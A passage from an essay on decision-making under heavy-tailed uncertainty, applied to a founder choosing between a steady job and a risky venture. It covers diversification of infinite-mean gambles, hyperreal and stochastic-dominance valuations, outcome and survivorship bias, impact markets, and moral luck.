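At an index of 1.5, the cap hardly affects the mean. At 0.5, the mean is the square root of the cap, while the median stays at about 4. Counting results above the cap as equal to it, instead of discarding them, raises the last two figures in the final column to 1,999 and 63,245.

Suppose the founder replaces her fixed estimate of 2,000 units for a big success with a Pareto distribution that has an index of 0.5 and a median of 2,000. The venture's expected value is then about 230 units with a cap of a million and about 7,100 with a cap of a billion. Her choice of cap may depend on a moral question, such as whether future people count. Raising the cap from 8 billion lives to 10¹⁶ would multiply the expected value of the big success by about 1,100.

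The cap matters less when she compares two long shots with the same tail, because a 2% chance of such a draw is twice as good as a 1% chance whatever the cap. She needs to know the cap only when comparing either long shot with a much less heavy-tailed option, like the steady post.

### Spreading the stake

In an ordinary portfolio, spreading money over many gambles leaves the average return unchanged and makes extreme results rarer, which appeals to risk-averse people. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved a different result for independent gambles that follow the same Pareto distribution with an index of 1 or below, which has an infinite mean. Splitting a stake among several of these gambles gives a better chance of exceeding any given return above the minimum than putting it all on one.

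With a minimum of 1 and an index of 0.5, one gamble has a 10% chance of returning more than 100 units per unit staked. Splitting the stake equally between two such gambles raises the chance to 14.1%. A gamble with half the stake must pay twice as much per unit to return the same amount, but at this index payoffs twice as large are only 1.41 times as rare, and there are two chances of getting one. At an index of 2 they would be four times as rare, so splitting the stake would roughly halve the chance of a very large return. If a gamble has a finite mean, splitting the stake can't raise the chance of a larger return at every level, because that would raise the average return, which splitting leaves unchanged.

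So anyone who prefers more to less should spread the stake, however much they like risk. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that equal shares are best, and suggests that this may explain why venture capital firms that are not risk-averse back many start-ups. The result also holds when each gamble pays only if an unlikely event occurs, provided the events are equally likely. They can even all occur or fail together, so the result is useful to a funder whose projects depend on one shared theory. The strict result fails if payoffs are capped, but if the cap is high enough, spreading still improves the odds of exceeding any given return across a wide range below the cap.

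The result doesn't extend to every gamble with an infinite mean. Two St Petersburg tickets at half stakes are at least as likely as one full-stake ticket to reach any given level. But three tickets at a third of the stake have a 23.8% chance of returning at least 8 units, compared with 25% for one full-stake ticket. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes extensions to gambles whose distributions differ from one another.

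The advice reverses for losses. If the possible harm from each of several projects has an infinite mean, dividing a fixed exposure among them makes the total harm more likely to exceed any given level, so it is better to concentrate the exposure on one project.

All this assumes that payoffs are proportional to the stake. That may be roughly true of money, but a founder who splits her time equally between two ventures may well fail at both, so the theorem is more useful to funders than to someone with one career.

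### Infinite values of different sizes

Ordinary arithmetic treats all infinite expectations as equal, so a half chance of playing the St Petersburg game has the same value as playing it for certain. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) avoids this by using the hyperreal numbers, which add infinite numbers of many sizes to the ordinary ones. Each hyperreal can be written as an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number that Ord calls ω, and 2, 4, 6, … represents 2ω.

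He defines the value of an infinite sum by its sequence of running totals, so 1 + 1 + 1 + …, with running totals 1, 2, 3, …, equals ω. For the St Petersburg game, he adds the contributions in order of payoff size. The running total up to payoff n is log₂ n, rounded down, so the game is worth log₂ ω, rounded down. This value is infinite but smaller than any positive real multiple of ω, and a 50% chance of playing is worth half as much. For the Pareto gambles, the method is equivalent to setting the cap at ω. If results above the cap count as zero, an index of 1 gives a value of ln ω and an index of 0.5 gives √ω − 1.

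The hyperreal value of a gamble depends on how one adds up its terms. Adding toss by toss instead of by payoff would make the St Petersburg game worth ω. When adding by payoff, doubling every prize raises the game's value to 2 less than twice the original. Some sums, such as 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, can be positive or negative depending on an arbitrary choice in constructing the hyperreals.

Ord also concedes that the game is worth more than any prize it can pay, so anyone who gave up something of the same infinite value to play would certainly regret it. But any finite value for the game is too low. If someone values it at 100 units, even a version that stops after 101 tosses, and pays nothing if no tails has come up, is worth 101.

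Without that arbitrary choice, the method ranks no more pairs of options than the simpler overtaking criterion, which prefers the option whose running total is higher from some point on. The method is also fanatical, because it ranks any chance of an infinite-mean payoff, however tiny, above the steady post. Ord's best guess is that the remedy is to limit how much morality demands, so that people may sometimes choose the lesser good.

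### Rejecting only what is dominated

Tarsney's theory in *Exceeding Expectations* does not need infinite numbers. It allows a person to choose any option unless another one stochastically dominates it. This rule is enough to rank the St Petersburg game above a half chance of playing it, and a Pasadena game with 1 unit added to every payoff above the original. Almost every decision theory rules out dominated options, but the claim that all other options are permissible is controversial.

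The theory alone gives little guidance on careers. The steady post is more likely to achieve 10 units and the venture is more likely to achieve 50, so neither dominates. The theory would even let someone choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000.

Uncertainty about the rest of the world changes this, as it did in Wilkinson's Egyptian example. Suppose the founder cares about the total good in the world. The steady post raises that total to a given level if the rest of the world falls short by up to 10 units. The venture raises it to that level if the shortfall is up to 50 units and she has the small success, or up to 2,000 units and she has the big one. If all shortfalls up to 2,000 units are about equally likely, each path's chance of making the difference is proportional to its expected value, 10 for the post and 24.5 for the venture, whatever the level.

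In reality some shortfalls are more likely than others, so the uncertainty must be wide enough. The next table uses a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides, and assumes a 95% chance that the rest of the world is within about 3,000 units of her best guess.

| Total good is at least | If she does nothing | Steady post | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 below her best guess | 93.23% | 93.30% | 93.32% |
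| Her best guess | 50.00% | 50.50% | 50.65% |
| 2,000 above her best guess | 6.77% | 6.83% | 7.23% |

The venture also has the best chance of reaching each level between and beyond these. With this kind of distribution, it dominates once the 95% range extends about 1,730 units either side of her guess. If the units are years of healthy life, anyone's uncertainty about the whole world is far greater than that.

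The tails of that uncertainty must also be at least as heavy as those of an exponential distribution. Under a bell curve, however wide, the steady post would be more likely to keep the total above some extremely bad level. Tarsney argues that our uncertainty has such heavy tails, partly because nobody knows how large the universe is. One prior that cosmologists have proposed for its volume has a tail index of 2/3. Under that prior, if the total good grows with the volume and life could be good or bad on average, the total has no defined expectation whatever she does. She can still calculate the expected difference between her two options, which is 14.5 units, and dominance gives the same ranking.

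### Where dominance gives out

Stochastic dominance agrees less closely with expected value as the probability of success falls. *Exceeding Expectations* considers a gamble with a 50% chance of costing one life and a chance p of saving two, for someone who is 95% sure of the value of the rest of the world to within 500 lives. The gamble has a positive expected value when p is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing when p is above about 25.2%. If success would save 2,000 lives instead, the thresholds are 0.025% and 0.3%, a 12-fold difference. When p is between the two thresholds, the dominance rule permits either choice. More uncertainty about the rest of the world narrows the gap, but for any given level of uncertainty, some probabilities of success are too small for the gamble to dominate, however many lives it could save.

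With a Laplace distribution whose 95% range extends three billion units either side of its centre, the St Petersburg game dominates any sure gain up to about 30 units. The theory allows a person to choose a larger sure gain over the game, even though the game's expected value is infinite.

One objection is that the theory leaves too many choices open. *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022), an online essay, calls it absurd to say that neither option is better whenever neither dominates, and recommends using dominance only when expected values fail. That is more useful to someone choosing a career, since she can rank ordinary options by their averages and use dominance when a heavy tail might leave an option with no mean. But it also brings back the fanatical verdicts in finite cases that Tarsney wanted to avoid.

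The dominance result also requires the venture's success to be independent of how well the rest of the world is going. A venture that succeeds only in worlds that are already doing well, unlike the riskier option in the coin example, loses some of its advantage at the bad levels and may no longer dominate the steady post. This is a realistic worry for a founder whose programme needs a stable government and a growing economy.

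Finally, the universe may be infinite, in which case the total good may be infinite or undefined before anyone acts. Tarsney does not fully solve this problem, but he points out that it is at least as serious for expected value theory.

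## Judging a choice after the result is known

A gamble that is good on average but usually fails will look like a mistake to most of the people who take it. Nine in ten founders who take the venture end up with nothing, and each can truthfully say that the steady post would have done more good. But given only what they knew when they chose, they would have the same reasons to choose the venture again.

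### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result reveals nothing new about the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from −3 for inexcusably wrong to 3 for clearly correct. In one case, a physician performs a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life, but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 points. When asked, seven of eight students said that results shouldn't count, but those seven showed the bias too.

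In another experiment, 40 people rated choices between simple gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. The case most like the venture was a choice between a sure $20 and a 10% chance of $200.

| Choice | Rating if the gamble wins | Rating if the gamble loses |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the gamble | 2.1 | −4.2 |
| Takes the sure $20 | 8.7 | 14.6 |

When people judged a choice between a sure $20 and a gamble for $200, they rated taking the $20 as wiser if the gamble would have lost, so results can affect opinions even of people who played safe. But the person who gambled and won got a lower rating than the person who took the $20 and missed out on $200, even though the two options had the same average payoff. Some of the criticism of failed founders may therefore come from a dislike of long shots, whatever the result.

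Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision himself, the gap was 0.77. The original gaps were 0.53 and 0.21, but those students saw both versions and some repeated their earlier answers, so the two studies' gaps aren't directly comparable. Dolan (2024), in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*, reports the same tendency among experienced pilots who judged decisions in simulated flights.

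Only 44 people in the online study said that results shouldn't count, and their ratings still differed by 0.64 standard deviations between success and failure. Most of the others thought that results should count, so their ratings were consistent with their view, though that view may be mistaken. Neither study had a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so we can't tell how much of the gap is praise for success and how much is blame for failure.

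### What a result can show

Baron and Hershey accept that results are fair evidence in two situations. A judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can infer some of that from the result, and a judge who sees the results of a series of similar decisions can estimate the odds. The strength of the evidence depends on how often good decisions fail.

Suppose half of all surgeons are careful and lose 8% of their patients in a certain operation, while the other half are careless and lose 40%. After one death, the chance that the surgeon was careful falls from 50% to 17%. Now suppose half of all founders have a sound plan with a 10% chance of success, and the other half have a plan with no chance of success. After one failure, the chance that the founder's plan was sound falls only from 50% to 47%. The failure is very little evidence that the plan was bad, so a critic who thinks it was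 needs to find a fault in the plan itself.

A long record of failure is also weak evidence. If an adviser thinks a venture's chance of big success is equally likely to be 1% or 0.3%, the lack of any big success among the 100 earlier ventures shifts the odds towards the lower figure by a factor of only two. The adviser's estimate of the venture's value falls from 17.5 units to 15.1, still more than the steady post's 10. A single big success among the 100 would have shifted the odds towards the higher figure by a factor of 1.7.

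People often react to a result more strongly than the evidence justifies. Aiyer and colleagues cite research showing that basketball coaches are more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even a narrow one that provides very little information.

### Better tests

The table compares how far different kinds of evidence would move the adviser from 1% towards 0.3%.

| Evidence | Factor by which the odds shift |
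|---|---|
| One founder has no big success | 1.007 |
| 100 founders have none | 2 |
| 425 founders have none | 20 |
| 1,000 founders have three | 30 |
| 3 of 100 founders pass an early milestone (explained below) | 39 |

The last row applies if every big success first passes a milestone, such as a government agreeing to a pilot, and one in ten ventures that pass it become big successes. If the chance of a big success is 1%, about ten founders in 100 should pass the milestone, and if it is 0.3%, about three should. Counting the milestones of 100 founders is then more informative than counting the big successes of 1,000. But this works only if the uncertainty is about how many ventures pass the milestone. If as many pass as hoped but they fail later more often than assumed, the early count will be misleading.

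Written forecasts are useful because people's memory of what they expected changes once they know the result. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment in which Baruch Fischhoff told people how a story had ended and asked how likely they would have considered that ending beforehand. Their estimates were higher than those of people who hadn't been told the ending. A founder who doesn't record her estimate may believe, after her venture fails or succeeds, that she always knew it would.

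One result can't show whether a 1% chance of a big success was a reasonable forecast, but a founder can also forecast many smaller steps, such as whether a ministry will agree to a meeting by March or whether 200 people will enrol. Suppose she gives each of 20 unrelated steps a 70% chance and only eight happen. If her forecasts were accurate, eight or fewer would happen only about once in 200 times. She would learn within a year or two that she is too optimistic, and could lower her estimate of the big success too.

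### Survivors as role models

Pooled results help only if they include the failures, which are hard to find. Failed founders, for example, take other jobs and are interviewed less than successful ones. Survivorship bias is drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain visible. Shulman avoided most of this bias when he estimated the odds of entering Parliament, because he started from a list of student presidents instead of politicians. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2004) reports that when the researcher Jerker Denrell asked experts on "best practices" whether they had studied failures, they said they hadn't, because they were interested in success.

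Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to protect them. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, showed one group five college graduates who had founded companies worth over $1 billion, such as Facebook and Spotify. A second group saw dropouts who had co-founded the same companies, and a third saw no examples. Everyone then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to build such a company, with a $1 bonus if their choice did. The analysis included only the 1,317 people who passed comprehension checks. To pass, people in the first two groups had to recognise that the examples were hand-picked. Among people shown graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those shown dropouts and 47% of those shown no examples. Most were at least fairly confident, and many invented reasons for their choice.

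Successes can still be informative if they are a representative sample and one other number is available. By Bayes' theorem,

P(success given a trait) / P(success) = P(trait among successes) / P(trait among everyone).

Biographies suggest the top of the right-hand fraction, and readers rarely know the bottom.

Even with both numbers, copying the winners can be bad advice. Suppose 1,000 founders run the usual venture and 1,000 others run a reckless version, with a 2% chance of 2,000 units of good and a 3% chance of 1,500 units of harm. The reckless version does 5 units of net harm on average, but it produces about 20 of the 30 biggest successes. The formula correctly implies that reckless founders are more likely than average to have one of these successes, so a student who studied those 30 careers would learn to be reckless.

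Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, describe a model by James March in which the winner among very many competitors is probably the one with the most variable results, whatever its average. They also cite an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American singles chart. Acts with a top-20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place on average with their next single, while acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted follow-up. Liu and Tsay attribute this to word of mouth, which multiplies early luck, so the biggest hits depend on luck the most. Where this feedback is weak, the most successful people are probably both better and luckier than the rest, so copying them makes more sense.

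### Paying for results

Employers and funders who judge by results also change which gambles people take. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a government official who can fund projects with a 10% chance of an amazing outcome. After five failures she will probably lose her job, however good the projects' expected value, while a success might earn her some praise or a modest raise. At those odds, the first five projects all fail 59% of the time. If a failure costs her f and a success earns her s, backing a project benefits her only when

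0.1 × s > 0.9 × f,

so a success has to be worth more than nine times what a failure costs. Turning the project down is safe because nobody finds out what it would have achieved. Her employer could reduce the problem by reviewing her reasons before the results arrive, and by judging all her projects together.

Paying for success without charging for harm creates the opposite problem. In an impact market, investors fund a charitable project at the start in exchange for certificates, and a charitable funder later buys the certificates of projects that worked. According to Scott Alexander's *Impact Markets* (2022), the attraction is that the funder only has to see which projects worked, while investors risk their own money on predicting which ones will.

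The version of the venture with a 0.5% chance of doing 5,000 units of harm is worth −0.5 units on average. If a funder pays $1 for each unit of good and nothing for harm, its certificates are worth $24.50 on average, the same as those of the harmless venture. An investor will pay up to that amount for a project that makes the world worse on average, and would pay the same if the disaster were ten times as bad. Alexander gives the example of a $1 million malaria project that does $20 million of net harm on average but pays its investor $3.75 million.

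Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, discuss a remedy in which funders pay the lower of a project's ex ante and ex post values. The harmful venture would then earn nothing even if it achieved 2,000 units. Taken literally, though, the rule also underpays good long shots. The harmless venture would earn $24.50 after either kind of success, but it succeeds only one time in ten, so its investor could expect $2.45, compared with $10 for the steady post. It would be better to use ex ante value only to decide which projects qualify, and then pay for the full result.

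Either version needs funders who follow the rule. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt point out that the price of a certificate depends on the most generous future buyer, so one careless funder can undo the restraint of the others. A reckless project that happened to work will also look, in hindsight, as if it had always been a good idea. Outside reviewers could judge the danger before the project starts, but that would require some of the prediction that the market was supposed to make unnecessary.

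Commenters on the post suggested making investors pay for harm. One proposal is a deposit, which the funder destroys if the project turns out harmful. To cover the full risk, the deposit would have to be $5,000, about 200 times the investor's expected profit. A deposit of $100 would lower that profit by only 50 cents. Another proposal is compulsory insurance that covers the whole harm. A fair premium would be 0.005 × $5,000 = $25, which turns the investor's expected profit of $24.50 into a loss of 50 cents, giving her the right incentive. But the insurer would need to know the chance of disaster and have enough money to pay for one. Betting against harmful projects doesn't work, because their certificates are worth $24.50 on average, and anyone who sells them short at a lower price can expect to lose money.

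The team behind one such market replied in *Going Forward* that prize contests have long had the same flaw without routinely causing catastrophes. It offered to remove risky certificates, cap certificate values and limit resale. These measures may be enough for a small contest whose entries can at worst be useless. In fields such as virology, where one entry could do enormous harm, the record of ordinary prizes offers little reassurance, and funding projects in advance, after reviewers have checked them, seems safer.

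### Credit, blame and luck

People who agree on what a result proves can still disagree about whether a lucky founder deserves more credit than an unlucky one. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck, a term Bernard Williams introduced in 1976 in an exchange with Thomas Nagel.

One position is that people deserve credit and blame only for what they control. Immanuel Kant held that a good will keeps its full worth even if it achieves nothing. On this view, a founder whose reasonable venture failed deserves as much credit as one who made the same choice, worked as hard and achieved 2,000 units. It also implies that if 1,000 founders each take a 0.5% risk of causing a disaster, all of them deserve the same blame, although only about five will cause one. Michael Zimmerman, who defends a version of this view, would say the successful founder is responsible for more good but is no more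 praiseworthy. Nagel pointed out that luck also shapes people's characters and the situations they face, so they may deserve credit for very little.

Williams thought that results can sometimes justify a choice. His example is a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art without knowing whether he has the talent. If he becomes a great painter, he has a justification that he would otherwise lack. Williams also distinguished between kinds of failure. If an injury on the journey stops the painter from working, the project was never tested, but if he paints and turns out to be mediocre, the choice was unjustified. By his reasoning, a founder's choice remains unsettled if her funding vanished in a recession, but she has lost her justification if her idea didn't work. That seems harsh when the attempt harmed nobody else, and more plausible when it harmed her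 family or staff.

Susan Wolf takes a position between these two. She thinks an unlucky person is no more blameworthy than a lucky one who acted the same way, but that a decent person takes responsibility for the consequences. A founder who accepts this would help her staff find new jobs and tell her donors plainly what went wrong, without concluding that she had been wrong to try.

Others treat praise and blame as tools for improving future decisions. Baron and Hershey note that punishing people more for worse consequences can make sense, since it is usually hard to find out what they knew when they acted, and the damage is a clue to how careless they were. By the same reasoning, a funder who has seen a founder's plan, her forecasts and how she spent the money hardly needs that clue, and should be willing to back her again if she decided reasonably and still failed. If she kept no records,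 the funder has little except the result to judge her by.
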